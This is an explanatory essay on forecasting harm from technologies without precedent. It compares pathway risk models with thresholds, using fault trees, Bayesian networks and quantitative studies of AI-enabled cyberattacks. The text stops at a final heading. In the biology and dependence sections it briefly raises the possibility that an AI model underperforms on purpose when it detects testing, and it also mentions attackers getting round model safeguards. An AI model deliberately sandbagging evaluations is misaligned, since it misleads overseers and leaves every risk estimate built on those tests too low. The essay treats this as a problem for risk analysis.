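# Forecasting harm from technologies without precedent: modelled pathways and thresholds in risk governance

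## Technologies without precedent and two ways to govern them

Risk governance means deciding how much danger a society will accept from a technology, and what the people who build and run it must do to limit that danger. It usually starts from a count of past accidents, and commercial aviation is the clearest case. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes a yearly tally. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 759,646 flights. Eight of the accidents were fatal. An insurer or a regulator can't predict which flight will have the next accident, but can expect a few dozen accidents in the following year and be roughly right. They can also check whether flying is getting safer. Fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

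Some technologies are too new to have an accident record. The physicists who set off the first nuclear device, in New Mexico in July 1945, had no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from. A company that finishes building an AI system with a new ability is in a similar position, because nobody has yet had the chance to misuse that ability. When a technology has never been used, the absence of accidents is not evidence of either safety or danger.

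Someone still has to decide whether to go ahead with the technology, and on what conditions. One approach is to trace the ways it could cause harm and estimate how likely each is. Another is to set a threshold on something measurable and impose duties on whatever crosses it.

### Three questions about risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines the risk of an activity through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each set of answers forms a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage. The risk is the set of all such triplets. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example of one triplet: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, that costs $100,000, injures two people and damages the environment and the owner's reputation.

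Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person give the same product, but few would call them the same risk. The product, called expected harm, is still useful for comparing safeguards. It is the number of attempts or occasions, times the probability that each succeeds, times the harm per success.

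Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In their example, the ocean is equally deep under a rowboat and under the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, but the passengers run very different risks. A harm pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "scenario". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between risk and hazard to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. They argue that an AI system's ability is a source of risk, and that how much harm it leads to depends on who uses it, against what target, and how well the target's owners have defended it.

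An analyst with an accident record can answer all three questions together. In aviation in 2025, the most common accidents were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and ground damage; the rate was 1.32 per million flights; and 394 people on board died. Without such a record, the answer about consequences often suffers least. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that theory is enough to show that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm, without anyone having to watch one explode. Theory and analogy also suggest things that can happen, although nobody can be sure the list is complete. The answer about likelihood suffers most, because the frequency comes from the accident record.

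Kaplan and Garrick argue that people can judge how likely an event is without a record of similar events. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To measure that confidence, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident that an event will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower assigns the event a probability of 0.632, even if it can happen only once. Kaplan's example of such an event is a mission to Mars. Without a record, the estimate depends on the quality of the judgement, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no prior data to calibrate on.

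### Degrees of precedent

Few technologies are entirely new. The economist Frank Knight (1921) gave a reason for this in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He argued that people predict by assuming that things of the same kind behave alike, and that they can manage the world's endless variety because it comes from different combinations of a limited number of properties.

An airliner of conventional design is a new instance of a known kind, so the accident rate of earlier airliners is a fair first estimate of its own. A nuclear power station, in the early decades of the industry, was closer to a new combination of known parts. Engineers had little experience of reactor disasters but a good deal of experience with pumps, valves and pipes. Jackson and colleagues recount how the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used this experience on a large scale, through fault trees and event trees.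 These diagrams break a large accident into smaller failures whose probabilities analysts can estimate and combine. The first nuclear explosive was a new kind of thing, at least at its most important step, because no engineer had seen any part of it release energy in that way.

AI is harder to classify. Jackson and colleagues say that risk analysis in the nuclear and aerospace industries relies on failures that engineers can specify and bound in advance, and that general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings do not meet this condition. That seems right about the systems themselves, but much of a pathway to harm that involves AI may have precedent. For example, criminals broke into hospital computers and demanded ransoms before AI could help them, and insurers and police have records of these attacks. Only the AI's part in such an attack is unfamiliar. Far less of a pathway has precedent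 if it begins with an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. It is therefore more useful to ask how much precedent a particular pathway has than how much the technology has.

### The reference class problem

Even with a long accident record, a forecaster has to choose which class of past cases to use. Suppose a passenger in 2025 is about to board an African airline's turboprop and wants to know the chance of an accident. IATA gives a rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights for all aircraft, 4.08 for turboprops, 7.86 for African carriers and 14.96 for African turboprops. If the airline is a member of IATA, the members' rate of 0.72 also applies. Her flight then belongs to all five classes, and the highest rate is about twenty times the lowest.

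The narrowest class resembles her flight most, but narrow classes contain few cases, so their accident rates can change sharply from one year to the next. Turboprops from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, which raised their rate from zero to 64.86 per million flights. Neither rate would be a sensible forecast for 2026.

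Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one is used. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that defining probability as something other than a frequency does not avoid the problem. An analyst could class a new AI system with new software products, with its maker's earlier systems, or with tools that criminals have taken up in the past. The problem is worse here than for the passenger, who has a count for each of her classes, because some of the most relevant classes for an AI system are empty. An analyst who uses a fuller class must argue that the new system is similar enough to the members of that class.

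### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past experience, how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances. Where they cannot form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique", he spoke of uncertainty. In these terms, airline safety is a matter of risk, while the likelihood of harm from a new weapon or a new kind of AI system is a matter of uncertainty.

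Later writers added ignorance. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes it from risk and strict uncertainty by what people know. Under risk they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, under strict uncertainty they know only the outcomes, and under ignorance they know only some of the outcomes. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, people under uncertainty cannot firmly say how likely an outcome is, and under ignorance they also cannot fully say what can happen. Andy Stirling's 2010 *Nature* article, *Keep it complex*, gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. In the early stages nobody had formally listed this as a possible risk, and only dissenters warned of it.

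Knight and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears. Knight grants that a person who faces a single decision will express an opinion as odds and act on it as on any other probability, but he denies that this makes the opinion a measurement. The difference matters to a regulator, who must defend the number to people who do not share the opinion.

Writers on AI such as Jackson and colleagues use "risk" in Kaplan and Garrick's wider sense, which takes in Knight's uncertainty as well.

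### One AI model, governed in two ways

A foundation model, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Developers produce a model by training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on the data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Uplift is how much a technology increases a person's chance of causing harm, or the harm caused. Bommasani and colleagues similarly urge policymakers to ask what risk a model adds to that of earlier tools such as search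 engines.

Now imagine a frontier model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. All the figures that follow are invented.

Analysts who govern the model by pathways begin by describing a way it could cause harm. For example, a criminal group obtains access to the model, uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, breaks in, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Suppose that without the model such groups make 200 attempts a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $4 million. Expected harm is then 200 × 0.02 × $4 million, or $16 million a year. With the model, more groups try and each attempt is more likely to succeed. If they make 300 attempts and 5% succeed, expected harm is $60 million a year, an uplift of $44 million.

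The analysts can then compare remedies. If the company screens its users and cuts the attempts to 240, expected harm falls to $48 million. If hospitals instead keep backups that halve the cost of each break-in, it falls to $30 million. Such comparisons are the best argument for pathways, because they show where along the chain a safeguard would do most good, which may be far from the AI model. Pathways also avoid burdening a developer whose powerful model adds little to any serious harm. Every assumption is stated, so a critic who thinks 5% is too high can recompute the result. Jackson and colleagues add that modelling is useful even before anyone has supplied a number, because it exposes gaps in the evidence and the steps at which an attack is most likely to fail.

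A regulator can apply a threshold to the same model without any of this. A threshold is a fixed value of one quantity, such as a level of risk, an ability or an amount of compute, above which certain duties apply. Here the rule might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or any model that solves more than 60% of the tasks in a benchmark of software flaws. The developer of such a model would have to let outsiders test it and protect it from theft before release.

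The case for a threshold rule starts from the weakness of the pathway estimate. Nobody knows that there will be 300 attempts or that hospitals are the target to worry about, and outside testing and protection against theft may help against attacks that no analyst has described. Two inspectors who apply the rule will usually agree, and a developer can tell in advance how to comply. Bommasani and colleagues, who call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", also discuss what an international scientific report on AI safety called the "evidence dilemma", in which measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be unnecessary, while a government that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Duties to test and disclose soften the dilemma somewhat, since they produce evidence even when the alarm was false.

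The drawback of thresholds is that crossing one does not show how much harm to expect. Jackson and colleagues make this criticism of ability thresholds in particular. A benchmark score indicates that an ability exists, but nobody can tell from the score alone how likely misuse is or whether the safeguards are proportionate.

Governments and companies already use both methods. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model serious risks using "state of the art" methods, a term it does not define. Several AI companies have published frameworks that set thresholds for their models' capabilities.

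Regulators can also combine pathway models and thresholds. Suppose a government will tolerate at most $36 million a year of expected harm from ransom attacks on hospitals. If there are 300 attempts a year and each success causes $4 million of harm, the success rate must stay at or below 3%. Analysts can then estimate which benchmark score corresponds to a 3% success rate and make that score the threshold. The pathway model justifies the threshold, and inspectors only have to check the score. Regulators can also start with a threshold that is easy to check, and use it to pick out the few AI models that deserve a full pathway study. Few people would object to either arrangement if the pathway model is good. Governing a technology is harder when nobody can build a pathway model that others trust, because any threshold would have to be justified without one.

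## How a harm pathway is modelled and given a number

A pathway model's credibility depends largely on how its makers built it. Researchers modelling the misuse of AI borrowed fault trees and event trees from reactor engineers, but faced difficulties that the engineers mostly had not.

### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes a harm at the top and works backward, asking what would have to happen just before it, then asking the same about each answer, until the events are simple enough for their probabilities to be estimated. The events are connected by AND gates, which require every event below them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one. For example, a hospital loses power only if the mains supply *and* the backup generator both fail. The generator fails if it has no fuel *or* if its starter motor breaks.

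An event tree starts from a first event and works forward, dividing at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. Each route from the first event to the end of a branch is one harm pathway, with its own probability and outcome.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined event trees with fault trees. It took a first event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and drew an event tree of what might follow, depending on whether there was electric power, whether the emergency cooling worked and whether the containment building held. Each branch needed the probability that a safety system would fail, but too few of those failures had been seen to estimate it by counting them. The analysts therefore drew a fault tree for each system, tracing its failure back to pumps that did not start, valves that stuck and operators who made mistakes. For these they had records or at least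 informed estimates. Multiplying the frequency of the first event by the probabilities along one route through the event tree gave the frequency of one accident sequence, and adding up the sequences gave the frequency of a class of accident. The study could thus estimate the frequency of reactor disasters that had never happened, although reviewers later criticised its margins of error as too narrow.

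### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to an attack. Take again the invented ransom attack on a hospital, with its success rate of 2%. An analyst could arrive at that rate by dividing the attack into three steps, all of which must succeed. (These figures are invented too.) The criminals break into the hospital's network with probability 0.5. Once inside, they reach the patient records undetected with probability 0.4. Once they have locked the records, the hospital pays with probability 0.1, because most hospitals can restore the records from backups. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

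0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Now suppose that an AI model raises the probability of breaking in to 0.9. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036. More than 96% of attacks still fail, mainly because of the backups. Even a model that guaranteed entry would raise the probability of success only to 0.04.

If the AI model had instead raised the chance of payment by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.5, it would have had a far larger effect, raising the total from 2% to 10%. Improving a step can at most double the total if the step already works half the time, but can multiply it by ten if the step works only a tenth of the time. Testing only how well an AI model breaks into networks will therefore reveal little about the danger to hospitals as long as they can restore their systems from backups.

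But the criminals may also be able to get paid by copying the records before locking them and threatening to publish the copies. Suppose this threat also works with probability 0.1, independently of the first. The chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, so the attack now succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.19, or about 0.068. An analyst who had not thought of publication would have put the risk at about half that. Leaving out a required step instead makes the risk look too large, because each step multiplies the total by a number below one.

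### From a benchmark score to expected harm

Risk modellers have failure records for pumps and valves but no comparable records for criminals using a new AI model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method for estimating the missing numbers. They developed it at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks.

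The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cybersecurity yield 560 combinations. They discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They favour attacks that have been common and attacks in which AI would probably help, and add a few novel elements for variety.

The modeller then builds a model of each scenario from four quantities: how many groups attempt the attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The modeller breaks the probability of success into smaller steps, much as in a fault tree. How finely to divide it is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate, but experts who judge a large step as a whole can draw on everything they know about how such steps turn out. Dividing it forces the modeller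 to name particular methods, and the list will miss some.

The authors then estimate a baseline, the harm that would occur without AI. They often take the figures from past incidents, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three.

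The fourth step is the first to involve AI. The authors choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, in practice a benchmark whose tasks they rank by difficulty. In the fifth step, they ask experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at, for example, writing the malware it needs. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers and may revise them.

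Joining the experts' answers gives a curve that maps benchmark score to probability. When a developer releases a new AI model, anyone who knows its score can read a probability off the curve without calling the experts together again. A single scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each uncertain quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values to get a figure for annual harm, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of totals gives, for example, the probability that annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values but not the chance that one attack does far more damage than the average. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate the total wherever a few extreme attacks do much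 of the damage.

They also make no allowance for routes they have not thought of. A "leak" term could cover these by giving the harm some probability even if every listed route fails. They acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. These range from amateurs sending phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to state agencies stealing secrets. In between are data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. It models ransomware against both small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large facilities, to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

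The models divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The attacker either succeeds or fails at each tactic, and has to succeed at all of them. Real attackers often get part of what they want, and they may use a tactic several times and do better at it after the first success. The models leave out these possibilities to limit how many numbers the experts have to supply.

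They also assumed that attackers can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by using a modified version of a model that anyone can download. The results therefore show what AI could add if access controls had no effect.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against a small firm, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, language models gave the estimates, instructed to answer as security specialists of various backgrounds, and a human expert checked for implausible values. Where both groups estimated the same scenario, they gave similar probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. For those quantities, the models' estimates of uplift were usually lower and more confident than the human ones. The human experts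 also disagreed with each other most about uplift in quantities.

With the AI systems available at the time, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose much further with a hypothetical AI model that solves every task in the benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. More attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate and greater damage each contributed to the increase in at least one scenario, but none explained most of it. AI helped most with three tactics: gaining initial access, running malicious code on the victim's machines and doing the final damage. Defenders could take this as a hint about where to spend money, though the gains varied widely within each tactic.

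Part of the hypothetical case soon became real. The case uses two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of 40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws), and the best Cybench score reported in it is 60%. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as too nearly solved to be useful. A curve relating Cybench scores to risk therefore has little room to show further progress, so experts would have to draw a new one from harder tasks.

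### Bayesian networks

The steps in the worked example were independent, but real steps often share causes. A hospital with a poor security team is easier to break into and also slower to notice an intruder. Suppose that half of all hospitals have weak security and half have strong security. At weak hospitals, the criminals break in, reach the records and obtain payment with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.19. At strong ones, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as before, and their product is still 0.02. But attacks now succeed at about 12% of the weak hospitals and almost none of the strong ones, so the overall success rate is about 6%, three times the product of the averages.

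A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each node stands for a variable and has a probability for each of that variable's possible states, and arrows show which variables influence others. In the example, arrows would run from the quality of the hospital's security to each of the three steps. Analysts can also reason backward from an observation. If they learn that criminals have broken into a hospital, the probability that its security is weak rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the criminals will reach the records rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

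Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks over older methods. They find fault trees too static for AI systems that keep changing, and note that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data. A Bayesian network can combine test results, expert opinion and reports on criminals' behaviour. New evidence about one variable also changes the estimates for the others.

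The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, with parts of fault trees inside them, and Murray and colleagues run their simulations on ranges that experts supplied. The larger difference is the networks' purpose. Murray and colleagues keep the structure fixed and enter a benchmark score to estimate annual harm. Jackson and colleagues want a network that its maintainers revise as incidents occur, and that gives the probability that risk has crossed the line from tolerable to intolerable.

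A model of harm from phishing, for example, has variables such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to the victim, and how many they send. In one experiment on tailoring, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an automated AI system had researched and written. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. On volume, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed 1,130,393 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

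Neither figure directly gives a probability of harm, because a click does not necessarily lead to theft and phishing could have grown for reasons other than AI. The modeller still has to judge how strongly each variable affects the next. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks are often unavailable, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network soon goes out of date if its keepers stop revising it.

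### An estimate in dollars

Anterola and colleagues carried the calculation through to a worldwide total. For each kind of attack, they estimated the expected harm from the extra attempts that AI would bring. For phishing that steals account passwords, for example, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that AI would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, as they assumed, the expected extra harm is $19.2 billion a year.

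They repeated this for ten kinds of attack, assuming that the public could use an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. The additional harm came to about $67.9 billion a year. Of this, $49.65 billion came from common, low-skill attacks: phishing, fraudulent business emails, off-the-shelf malware and ransomware against small firms. Skilled criminal attacks on larger firms added $18 billion. The most sophisticated attackers added only about $0.25 billion, because AI at this level was assumed not to help them much.

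The calculation starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated this figure earlier in 2026 from surveys of British businesses and American individuals and from global spending on security. For comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a lower bound. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, and they acknowledge that the large share of low-skill attacks is therefore their choice and not a finding.

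They also chose how many attempts AI would add and, for most kinds of attack, how many of these would succeed. They took the success rate from a test of the AI model only for skilled attacks on larger firms. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts, so they used 0.6. They calculate that an AI model that never completed that attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, so nearly three-quarters of the total does not depend on any measurement of the AI.

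The paper bases its strong claims on a weaker conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a Californian law that counts a single incident causing that much property damage as a catastrophe. The paper notes that a yearly total is a different measure. At the low end of the baseline, $100 billion, the estimate of added harm is still $13.6 billion. This check varies only the baseline. With the low baseline, the paper's other modelling choices would have to overstate the harm by a combined factor of about 14 before the conclusion failed.

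### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons but did not arrive at a number. They divided the pathway into broad stages, from planning, through obtaining and preparing materials, to release. The early stages depend mostly on information, which language models have helped with most. The later ones require physical materials and practical skill, and an attacker who fails at any required stage fails altogether. As with the hospital's backups, help with the early stages may therefore raise the overall probability only slightly.

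In cybersecurity, a modeller can check estimates against decades of reports on break-ins and losses, and correct those that do not fit. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have hardly occurred in modern times, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still give a probability for each stage, but there are no outcomes to check these estimates against. From the record, Murray and colleagues conclude only that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit applies to those years and is less informative about a future with more capable AI.

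Evidence on what AI contributes is also thin. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, compared teams that had language models with teams that had only the internet. They found no significant difference in how workable the teams' plans were, but the AI models they used are now far out of date. In trials by Anthropic, participants with AI help scored 1.82 times as high as those without, and 1.97 times as high with a later model. Anthropic judged the next model to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results were reported without margins of error, so both the rise and the dip may be due to chance. A model might also have underperformed if it detected that it was being tested.

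The paper found no test that covers the whole pathway, still leaves room for higher scores, and is accepted beyond a single company. It also warns against relying on the later stages to block attacks, because progress in laboratory automation may weaken the practical barriers and some stages allow more than one route, so a single low probability would understate the risk. For biology, then, the method showed which measurements are missing.

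### Dependence, adaptation and missing outcomes

In the example of weak and strong hospitals, a single shared cause tripled the answer. A realistic model has many possible connections. Ten parameters form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and the parameters in any pair may vary together. Few experts would have the patience or the knowledge to estimate all 45 relationships as well as the ten values.

Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the probability of each step *given* that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole sequence, provided the experts answer the question as asked. In the hospital example, the right answer for reaching the records is 0.64, but an expert could give the general average of 0.4 without any obvious sign of the mistake. The models also do not link the number of attackers to the success rate, even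 though more groups will presumably attempt an attack that usually works. Anterola and colleagues likewise treat their ten kinds of attack as separate, but criminals often use stolen passwords to begin a ransomware attack.

The most serious connection between the scenarios may be that they all rely on tests of what an AI model can do. If those tests understate the model's abilities, because the testers did not draw them out fully or because the model deliberately did badly, every estimate based on the tests is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other parameter in a risk model that included it.

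Unlike reactor parts, criminals look for ways round improvements in security, and defenders also change what they do. Anterola and colleagues counted no benefit from defenders' use of AI. They point out that this assumption is weakest for low-skill attacks, which make up most of their estimate, because they judge defensive AI to be most mature against phishing and common malware. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm from low-skill attacks, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18.25 billion would remain. The estimate could instead be too low, because they treated extra attacks as a percentage of what human criminals already attempt, and AI agents that work without supervision could launch many more.

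An airline analyst can correct such errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes at the end of each year, but modellers of AI misuse mostly have to compare one estimate with another. Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human ones, and estimates based on one benchmark with those based on another. They concede that two methods can both be wrong even when they agree.

Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of skilled attacks on larger firms in two ways. Their simulated network gave 0.6. Multiplying probabilities for the separate phases, taken from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small firms, gave 0.084, about a seventh as much. Anterola and colleagues used the higher figure in their total and describe the discrepancy as an open question. With the lower figure, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Part of the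 gap may arise because taking over a company's network and holding a small firm to ransom are different tasks. Even so, a sevenfold difference between two reasonable methods on a single input gives some idea of how uncertain the other inputs must be.

Risk models can be tested in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues propose to publish predictions before trials that measure uplift, and to check their models against security companies' records. One of their models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks in which it locks data and threatens to publish it. They expect an increase large enough for security companies to notice, so if none appeared, that would count against the risk model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI models keep improving and criminals' habits keep changing, which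 makes a rise hard to attribute to one level of ability.

Jackson and colleagues suggest several checks that can be made sooner. Specialists can judge whether the network seems to measure what it should, whether its structure matches the known course of attacks, and whether it omits important variables. Modellers can compare its results with exercises in which testers act as attackers. They can also give it data from before a known incident and see whether it predicts what followed. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model could pass most of them and still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten.

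### Rankings when the total is wrong

The modellers put little weight on their totals. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They offer comparisons within and between scenarios to indicate what the method could do. Anterola and colleagues consider the structure of their calculation more important than its dollar value. These positions make most sense if a model can rank safeguards correctly even when its total is badly wrong.

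Many errors in a model's estimates don't change which safeguard ranks best. If criminals make ten times as many attempts on hospitals as the analysts believe, the estimates of expected harm are ten times too low both with and without each safeguard, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true of an error in the average loss, or in any other factor that the safeguards don't affect.

Sometimes, however, a ranking only reflects the modellers' assumptions. Anterola and colleagues estimate $135.8 billion of additional harm a year if anyone can download the AI model, $67.9 billion if the public can use it online, $39.3 billion if safety filters screen that use, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. They obtained these figures by multiplying their estimate for public online use by a factor they had chosen for each kind of release. The calculation is therefore not evidence that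 filters or vetting work as well as the figures imply, though few people would dispute the order.

Leaving a route out of the model can also reverse the ranking of safeguards. Suppose the invented hospital, with the AI model in use and a 0.9 chance that criminals break in, can afford only one of two safeguards. Better backups would cut the chance that it pays to recover locked records from 0.1 to 0.02. Monitoring would cut the chance that intruders reach the records from 0.4 to 0.2. In a model that omits the threat to publish, the probability that an attack succeeds is 0.036. Backups reduce it to about 0.007 and monitoring to 0.018, so the hospital should buy backups. When the model includes the threat to publish, the probability starts at 0.068. Backups reduce it to 0.042 and monitoring to 0.034, so the hospital should choose monitoring.

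Backups do not protect against publication, whereas monitoring works against both threats because it acts before they diverge. It would work equally well against a threat the analysts had not thought of, as long as the criminals needed to reach the records to carry it out. Analysts who doubt they have listed every route therefore have a reason to prefer safeguards at the steps most routes share, even where another safeguard ranks slightly higher in their model.

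## Whether the list of pathways can be complete

The hospital in the last example would have bought the wrong safeguard because its analysts had left out the threat to publish. Any pathway model can fail in this way because it counts only the pathways in it. With a new general-purpose technology, the pathways that nobody has listed may carry much of the risk. The model's total is therefore not an upper bound, a figure that the risk does not exceed. A regulator needs such a bound to declare the technology safe, so a pathway model alone is not enough.

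As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued in the 1970s that the list of things that can go wrong is infinite, any analysis is finite, and the scenarios to worry about are the ones the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a point about risk analysis but deny that it is a reason not to build reactors. Whatever society does instead also carries risks, and any list of those risks will be incomplete too, so incompleteness is not a reason to prefer one option over another.

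That reply assumes that the gaps are about equally large. They may not be, because some options have an accident record, and a record includes accidents that nobody foresaw. IATA's tally includes every crash, whether or not an analyst had listed its cause. But a harm that builds up gradually can be missing from both the record and the list for decades, even when the option is familiar. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, point out that accidents to coal miners had long been recognised as a harm of coal-fired electricity, while scientists were slow to discover what acid rain was doing to ecosystems.

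### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row labelled "other" to the list of scenarios, to cover every scenario not listed elsewhere. The list is then logically complete, and the critic's worry becomes a question of what probability to give the extra row. They answer it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They say that some evidence is always available, namely that no scenario in the "other" row has happened yet, since the analysts would have listed any that had.

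A record without unlisted accidents can rule out a high accident rate much sooner than it can help distinguish between low ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose analysts think that unlisted accidents happen either once in 100 reactor-years or once in 10,000, and consider the two rates equally likely. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−*rT*). Over 500 reactor-years, that chance is 0.7% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. After 500 reactor-years without an unlisted accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to less than 1%. If the analysts are instead choosing between once in 10,000 reactor-years and once in 100,000, the same record lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%.

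When nobody has used a technology, *T* is zero, so the analysts' starting probabilities don't change. The "other" row lets them include the critic's worry in the calculation, but the number they put there is a guess.

Even for a technology in use, the "other" row always shows zero past accidents, because analysts move each unlisted accident to the list once it happens. A team that has been surprised ten times therefore enters the same zero as a team that has never been surprised. To correct for this, analysts would need a different kind of evidence, a count of past surprises.

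The row also needs a figure for damage, and an accident that nobody has imagined could do almost any amount. Physical limits sometimes put a ceiling on it. A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains, so the contents of the core limit the release by any route, listed or not. No comparable quantity limits the harm people could do with a general-purpose AI model.

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk raises a further problem because its set of scenarios contains only those the analysts can think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that this makes risk relative to the observer. In their example, based on a Los Angeles case, some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the box carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

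Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, revised the definition of risk because different methods of searching for scenarios produce different lists for the same problem. They did not think this mattered in practice, but it was awkward in theory, since two lists would count as two different risks. In the revised definition, an analyst's list approximates a "true" set of scenarios, which belongs to the problem and does not depend on the search method. A scenario is in the true set even if no analyst thinks of it. Completeness is then the degree to which the list matches the true set, although nobody can inspect the true set to make the comparison.

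### The car that would not start

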